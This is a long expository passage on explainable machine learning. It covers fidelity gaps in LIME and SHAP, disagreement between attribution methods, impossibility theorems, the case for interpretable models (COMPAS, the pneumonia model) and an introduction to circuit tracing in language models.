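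Averaging can hide errors even in an explanation of a single decision. LIME's fidelity is an average over a neighbourhood of artificial variations. A person who reads that two features mattered will apply the explanation to cases that share those features, which are only part of the neighbourhood. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that an explanation can be accurate on average but wrong for those cases. In the paper's experiments, LIME had the better average fidelity but lacked a constraint that rules out this failure.

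Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how fidelity varies between social groups. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate, and computed

gap from average = largest value, over all groups, of (overall fidelity − fidelity within the group)

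as well as the average difference between pairs of groups. The results for LIME explaining the neural networks, in percentage points, were:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst group's gap from average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
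| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so checking only the average would have missed the large gaps. The group with the worse explanations can be the larger one. With two groups, dividing the first gap by the second gives the better-explained group's share of the people. In the income data that share is about a third, so the worse-explained sex was the majority.

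SHAP's gaps were zero when it used every feature, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction. They always reproduce the output for the case being explained, but this is no evidence about any other case. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

Attempts to close the gaps between groups had mixed results. Retraining LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases they got wrong narrowed the gaps for three of the four neural networks. Giving the global decision trees equal numbers of examples from each group mostly did not help. Making the bar exam model itself fairer cut the tree's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but a second measure, based on how well the tree ranked people, got slightly worse. Pushing fairness further made the model predict that more than 99% of students would pass.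 The explanation "everyone passes" would then have over 99% fidelity, which is another reason to be wary of high average fidelity.

More recent work finds gaps in other settings. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP had significantly lower fidelity for minority patients. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five older language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". There was a statistically significant difference between the sexes in 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least the size that statisticians conventionally call small. These figures cover the complexity and stability of the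 explanations as well as their faithfulness.

The gaps persisted in models trained from scratch on balanced data, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause. But those models had to identify the gender in each sentence, so gender mattered as much as it could. On data about reoffending, where gender mattered less, differences were less common. The study is good evidence that the methods themselves contribute to the gaps, but it doesn't show how much harm gaps of this size do.

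Companies increasingly use language models to turn SHAP values into letters that applicants can read, which can introduce further errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write such letters for 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education. They disclosed each person's sex, age or other protected attribute to the language model, withheld it, or swapped it for another value. The language models made plausible but false statements about certain feature values, and these errors were more common for groups in which those values were more common. Disclosing the attribute also led to less explanation or a more negative tone for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes. Using a more faithful language model removed the gap in errors,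 and withholding the attribute removed most of the other differences. However, the study checked the letters against the SHAP values rather than the model that made the predictions, so a letter could pass the test and still mislead if the SHAP values were misleading.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME's weights and Shapley values are on different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy count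 towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

and stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. Two further measures compare the order of any features the user cares about. The researchers applied them to LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which are the rates at which a model's output changes as each input changes. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

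For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some people. Agreement on the top five features was higher, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

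Methods can disagree and still be correct if they measure different things. For the refused applicant, the narrow LIME fit gives the payment record the largest weight, while Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0) give it zero. Both are correct, because LIME estimates what would happen if her record changed and the Shapley value divides up the score she already has. The gradient methods seem to disagree for the same reason. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case and multiplies it by the distance travelled. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed, which is unsurprising because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures something closer to contribution.

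Most users do not seem to choose between methods on this basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, and Gradient × Input in 7%. Their reasons included that a method's paper was more recent, that its theory was better, or that its result fitted their intuitions. Of the 14 who met disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but it is worrying that someone could settle a conflict about why a defendant was rated high-risk by picking the explanation that already seemed plausible.

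*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Such training could help if it makes the model behave more simply around each case. But agreement alone is a poor target, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What attributions cannot reveal

People often read an attribution as a prediction about change. If income lowered the score, they expect a raise to increase it, and if a feature got an attribution of zero, they expect changing it to have no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for a large class of methods and models, these inferences can be no better than guessing.

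The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

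The inference fails for two invented lenders that score applicants only on income. Both compare an applicant who earns $30,000 with someone who earns $50,000. Lender A adds one point for every extra $1,000, so the applicant scores 20 and the other person 40. Lender B subtracts one point for every extra $1,000 up to $40,000 and adds three points for every extra $1,000 above that, so its score falls from 20 at $30,000 to 10 at $40,000, then rises to 40 at $50,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 20 − 40 = −20 for both lenders. But a $5,000 raise would increase the applicant's score to 25 at lender A and reduce it to 15 at lender B.

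The reverse can also happen. If a lender matched lender A for incomes up to $40,000 but ignored any income above that, it would give the other person 30 points and attribute −10 points to the applicant's income. Her explanation would differ from lender A's, even though a $5,000 raise would have exactly the same effect for her at both lenders.

The proof generalises this trick. Choose any behaviour for the model near the applicant, and any attribution. Some model has both, because its behaviour further away can be bent until the attribution comes out as required. Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls as income grows. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the hardest rising model, and sensitivity the chance for the hardest falling one. Then

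specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and someone who tosses a coin already gets 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say that features with enough distinct values would also work. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a type flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

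The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient were sometimes much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and every method was near chance on the images.

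People use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change, although a defender of SHAP could fairly reply that they were never meant for this, and the theorem does not make the division of the score incorrect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is linear, every method tested recovers its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for questions about small enough changes, though SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail there because they depend on the distant baseline. The theorem also does not cover the toy lender, whose two inputs are yes-or-no answers, so four queries reveal the entire rule.

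Direct queries also work for larger models, at a price. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε when one feature changes by up to δ. Trying n random changes never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries at roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features.

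*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a second impossibility result. It shows that one number per feature cannot capture even some very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features, and it proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead. For the toy lender, this would mean assigning the 40 points to the job and the clean record together rather than splitting them.

### Current scores and direct checks

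Published scores for attribution methods are hard to compare. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the model and LIME often did worse. Most recent benchmarks use a different measure, usually how the output changes when the software removes or alters the features that an explanation ranks highly.

On one such test, in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79, compared with 0.58 for random attributions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that both methods failed its faithfulness test 6% of the time on California house prices, but 20% (LIME) and 26% (SHAP) of the time on wine quality. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), when the test removed three features,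 LIME scored 0.98 on a neural network and 0.62 on a model built from boosted decision trees, while SHAP scored 0.84 and 0.62. For the boosted trees, the score stayed at about 0.62 even when the test removed 82 features, so it is hard to tell from it how well either method ranked them. The same method can evidently do well on one model and badly on another, so a published average cannot replace testing the model in question. Explanations can also be manipulated, so whoever tests them should not benefit from a good result.

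One alternative is to test an explanation's individual claims on the model. Software by Kim and colleagues has a language model draft an explanation, split it into claims and plan a test for each doubtful one. If the draft attributes an action to a feature, the software edits that feature and runs the model again. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges those it cannot settle.

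Kim and colleagues tried this on three programs trained to play a survival game, each with different goals. To score an explanation, they had the language model that wrote it use the explanation to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, then ran the program to check the predictions. This tests simulatability with a machine as the reader. Over 41 questions, explanations with checked claims scored 0.46, while the best competing method scored 0.20. The same system without the checks scored 0.17, even though its explanations were rated 0.99 for fluency. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft instead of testing it gave 0.18, so the improvement came from running the program rather than the extra rewriting.

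At a score of 0.46, more than half the predictions were still wrong. The predictions also came from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation that made easy claims had an easier test. No human readers took part. The system processed about two and a half times as much text with checking as without it.

Their results on ordinary tables of data show a weakness in simulatability as a measure, because a reader may predict a familiar kind of model well while learning very little from the explanation. A language model with no access to the explained models scored 0.74 on these data, compared with 0.70 for checked explanations and 0.5 for guessing. It already contained rough information about what predicts diabetes, bad loans and reoffending, and the explained models had learned much the same patterns. Kim and colleagues then removed each model's most important feature and retrained it. The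 language model's score on the reoffending data fell from 0.78 to 0.54, while checked explanations averaged 0.71 across the three datasets.

Passing a direct check shows only that a claim holds for the inputs tried. For example, a clean record would have got the refused applicant her loan, but an applicant without a stable job would be refused even with a clean record.

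## Using a simple model instead of explaining a complex one

Nobody has to check an explanation against the model if the explanation is the model. Some models are simple enough for a person to read the decision rule itself, and researchers call these interpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use them instead of explaining "black boxes", her term for models that are secret or too complicated to understand. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

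1. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. So any explanation that is simpler than the model, and does not make it redundant, must be wrong somewhere.
3. People cannot tell where it is wrong, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, somebody can build an interpretable model that predicts just as well.
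5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The first two premises hold for surrogate models but not for counterfactuals. The two-question tree from earlier matches every decision the toy lender makes, and Rudin would tell the lender to use the tree itself. The counterfactual "A clean record would have got you the loan" is true and much shorter than the lender's rule. Like Barocas and colleagues, Rudin objects that the lender cannot know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

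The third premise is too strong. Rudin reasons that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. But the lender can run both the model and the surrogate on an applicant and check whether the outputs match. This check misses explanations that give the right output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is a surrogate whose explanation for a defendant's high-risk score is that he is black, when the model uses only age and criminal record.

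The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because without it people would have to choose between predictive accuracy and a rule they can read. Rudin calls it a myth that this choice is unavoidable. She points out that a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, shows the trade-off as a smooth curve but is not based on any data.

### Three kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that finds the best list for a set of records. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

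- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the cases to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds them one rule at a time and drops any beginning that cannot lead to a better list than the best found so far. For example, if the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, its total is 0.355. If the first two rules of another list already get 35% wrong, its total will be at least 0.36 however it continues, because later rules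 only affect people whom the earlier ones skipped. Once the program has tried or ruled out every list, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

A sparse score adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives an example, also found by a program, that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, and so does release between the ages of 18 and 24. Release at 40 or older subtracts a point, and two further items about prior arrests can add one each. The total converts to a probability:

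risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, to whom neither of the further items applies, scores 2 and has a risk of 73%.

An additive model replaces the points with curves. Like the toy lender's formula, it adds up functions of single inputs and of pairs of inputs. A person can graph each function, look up what an applicant's income contributes, and add up the contributions. Unlike LIME's weights, these contributions are the numbers the system itself adds up.

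A model can be too large to understand as a whole even when every part is readable. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, presents an additive model with 4,456 terms that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A doctor can see which terms raised one patient's risk, but nobody will read the graphs for all the terms. Rudin herself cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once.

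### COMPAS

Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial product, to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculation secret. Angelino and colleagues compared COMPAS with rule lists from CORELS on 6,907 defendants from Broward County, Florida, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. On defendants left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Random forests and other standard methods did not do better than the rule lists by a statistically significant margin.

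None of these models is very good, since always predicting "no" would have been right for the 54% of defendants who did not reoffend. The comparison also reduces a ten-point score to a yes or no, and the rule lists may have benefited from training on records from the same county. Still, it is hard to see how the secrecy helped. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) does not recommend using the rule list in court. It describes the rule list as valuable because people can see what it computes and criticise it.

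COMPAS also shows how a surrogate can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores and reported, in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that the regression got the effect of age wrong. They plotted the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. If COMPAS used age as its published guide says, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

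Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so a regression that understates how steeply risk scores rise among the young can attribute some of that rise to race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. Using the three broad age bands in ProPublica's data would cause much the same problem, since people within a band still differ in age. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve from the scores, adding race to a flexible model only reduced its error in predicting the remainder from 0.520 to 0.506.

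They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, once age and criminal history are taken into account. They admit that this, too, is a guess about a secret model based on its outputs. They did not have defendants' answers to the questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the scores, and they expected those answers to be correlated with race. Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was only an informal description, which suggests that the researchers were right about the curve.

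Secrecy also makes clerical errors harder to find. Rudin notes that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing a mistake. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items on the COMPAS form measure a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues count at most 26 that affect the score for violent crime, which lowers the chance of an error affecting that score to 23%. For a rule list that uses age, sex and prior offences, the chance is 3%.

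COMPAS is a better example of the problems with secrecy than of the problems with complexity because, according to Rudin, its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the company published it.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same problem had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent such patients home.

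The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective. They could fix that, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model, for use on patients.

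Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model with 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. They compared models by AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also includes the model of hospital readmissions.

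| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but it was visible on a graph. A doctor could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, which had gone unnoticed in the original study. The heart-rate graph revealed that the records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered it normal.

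A good post-hoc explanation might have exposed the asthma pattern too. In a similar case, a neural network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. Even Rudin thinks either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed this. The additive model's clearer advantage is that a doctor can correct one term and know exactly what has changed.

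*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that a model in this case scores better on the test data if it predicts that asthmatics will survive. That model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care, but dangerous for a doctor deciding who needs that care. Correcting it for the doctor may well lower its measured accuracy.

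### Why many models fit equally well

It may seem surprising that a four-line list can match a random forest. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in some class that perform about as well as the best. In symbols, it is every model f for which

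error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy the user will tolerate. The Broward County data provide an example. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on different portions of the records, it produced lists with different age limits. A list that ignored sex also had similar accuracy to COMPAS.

Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, roughly that the set is large enough and that simple models can approximate the complex ones well.

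Chance is one reason the set may be large. Whether a defendant is arrested again depends on many unrecorded things, so a very detailed model will partly fit accidents in the training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that analysts respond to such noise by restricting themselves to simpler models, and that a larger share of those models then perform about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts that this effect may be weaker in problems without noise. A clear photograph of a husky leaves little doubt about what it shows, so there is less reason to expect a simple model to recognise it as well as a complex one does.

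Having many good models also creates a fairness problem. Two models that each classify 90% of people correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they misclassify different people. A lender that picks the most readable of these models is therefore also choosing who gets a loan, perhaps without realising it.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

For data in tables, using a simple model usually loses little accuracy. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on those data. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the interpretable models were the most accurate. The choice of algorithm changed performance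 by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

Recent comparisons mostly find little or no gap in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models. The model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) averaged 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the opaque model it was adapted from. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and the user can see the weights. A neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so the user can see which cases mattered but not why the network treated them as similar. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on two datasets and fell slightly behind on three.

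*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. Out of 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank about 170 more correctly. This is strong evidence against the general claim in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that black boxes have no performance advantage, but not against Rudin's more careful claim that a trade-off is not inevitable.

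*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model as small as possible took significantly longer to train. The best methods for predicting a number were a type of additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

Images are harder, because a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those in its stored images of that species. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons shown to the user are part of the actual calculation. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning*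 (2021) made a similar claim. But only the last step is readable, so the user can see that two throats were rated as similar but not which features made them so.

No rule list or sparse score can handle open-ended text tasks such as summarising a contract or answering a patient's questions, and the language models that can have billions of weights. Rudin's fourth premise is therefore well supported for loans and bail, uncertain for medical images, and false for tasks that require a language model.

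### Wrong decisions and wrong explanations

A lender choosing between the two approaches has to weigh wrong decisions against wrong explanations. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions with a complex model that is right 90% of the time, and explains them with a surrogate that has 95% fidelity. It makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and for 500 applicants the surrogate implies a different decision from the one the model made. An interpretable model that is right 88% of the time makes 1,200 wrong decisions, but every explanation matches the rule used to make the decision. Choosing the interpretable model would therefore mean 200 more wrong decisions and 500 fewer wrong explanations.

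We cannot simply subtract one of these numbers from the other, because the two kinds of error have different effects. A wrong decision may deny a loan to someone who would have repaid it. A wrong explanation may do an applicant no harm, or it may lead her to spend a year fixing the wrong problem. The lender can also find the 500 mismatches by running both models, and withhold those explanations. Running both models does not reveal explanations that give the wrong reason for the right decision, so the 500 do not include them.

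People may also find it easier to correct a model's errors when they can read its rules. If reviewers caught 200 of the interpretable model's 1,200 errors, or one in six, and introduced no new ones, it would do as well as the unreviewed complex model. Rudin similarly notes that judges often know things that are not in the database. A judge who can see how many points a prior arrest adds has some idea how much a drug treatment programme should count against it.

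*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends the complex model. It turns explanations into a predictor and measures how much worse that predictor is than the black box. The loss comes entirely from features that depend on one another, and at the correlations typical of tabular data it amounts to 1–2% of R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and shows nearly everything an interpretable model would. But Rudin can reply that if the predictor built from the explanations is nearly as good as the black box, and people can read it, they should use it instead.

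Sullivan objects to the second premise because science relies on useful falsehoods such as the ideal gas law, so a partly false explanation is not necessarily bad. Sullivan also cites several philosophers who question the value of explanations altogether and would judge models by their reliability instead. This view is clearly appealing in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and most patients would prefer a correct diagnosis from an opaque model to a wrong one from a simple model. If the simple model were two percentage points less accurate, using it would mean 200 more wrong diagnoses in every 10,000.

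That is a good reason not to give up much accuracy for simplicity, but it assumes that doctors know how reliable the model is. The pneumonia models passed their tests on past patients because the asthma pattern was in the test data too. A clinical trial could have exposed the error, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) compares reliability testing, post-hoc explanation and interpretable design for medicine, and finds interpretable design the most promising. Grote is concerned that opacity makes it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients and that doctors can use it well.

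Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The second is easier to defend because it does not assume that the difference in accuracy is small. Before deciding what to buy, a hospital could see whether it would lose two points of accuracy, or none, by choosing the interpretable model.

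## How explanations of internal structure are built for neural networks

A bank may be able to replace a complex credit model with a rule list, but no rule list can summarise a contract. To learn how a language model summarises one, researchers have to study the network itself, and having all its weights is not enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns.

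A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in a series of layers. A typical layer has two parts: attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token with many artificial neurons. All of this is ordinary arithmetic, and a researcher with the model's weights could print out every result.

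Many neurons, the obvious parts of a network to study, respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading concepts over several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. "Dog" activates the first neuron, "tax" activates the second, and "violin" activates both. The first neuron then responds to both "dog" and "violin", so someone who looks only at that neuron cannot tell which concept is present.

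Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for more meaningful parts and work out how they interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a method for doing this, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. The method was applied to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. A group including Lindsey, Ameisen and researchers from Google DeepMind and three other outside organisations has since replicated and extended the work.

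### Learned features and the replacement model

Circuit tracing starts by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units are learned features. These are not input variables like income, but components that each respond to some pattern, such as the word "digital". A learned feature reads the list of numbers x at one layer and computes

activation = w · x if this exceeds the feature's threshold, and 0 otherwise

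where w is the feature's own list of weights. It can then contribute to the imitated output of its own layer and of every later layer. For layer ℓ, the imitation is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ activation × output weights for layer ℓ

summed over all learned features in layers 1 to ℓ. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term measures how far the transcoder's outputs are from the real MLP outputs y. The penalty pushes the transcoder to use only a few learned features at a time, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. The formula does not measure whether a feature is meaningful, so people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it.

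The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million learned features, of which 88 were active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. People's labels for the features add further errors. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually too coarse. When they studied addition, they could check each feature against every problem with numbers up to 99, and found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

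The replacement model is the original network with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. In this model, an error in one layer affects the input to all later layers, so errors build up. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had selected prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure may differ for ordinary text.

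Because a replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original model. They also add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, much as SHAP values always add up to the model's output, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

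So the explanation describes a simplified model, and looking inside the network has not solved the accuracy problem. The local replacement is a surrogate, like LIME's straight line. It has to imitate every layer instead of only the final output, which is much harder, but it can still be wrong about how the original works. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare replacement models to the model organisms of biology, such as the mice that scientists study in place of people. The comparison seems apt, since results from mice are often useful but have to be checked in humans.

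### The attribution graph

Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". To explain how, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active learned features, the corrections for what the transcoder missed (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An arrow from one learned feature to another has the strength

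strength = activation of the first × weight from the first to the second

and the strengths of all the arrows into a learned feature add up to the number that it compares with its threshold. The perceptron that copied the toy lender works the same way. For an applicant with a stable job and a clean record, it receives two arrows of strength 1, and their total of 2 is above its threshold of 1.5.

The acronym graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates learned features that promote its first letter in the right position. These activate features for longer pieces such as "DA", and then features for "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that already begins with N. "National" has hardly any effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly influences attention, which the graph does not explain.

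The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They rescale the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, put them in a table A, and calculate

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

where A contains the direct effects, A² the effects that pass through one intermediate node, and so on. They then delete the nodes with the least influence on the output. The default setting typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. For another acronym, the results were:

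| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

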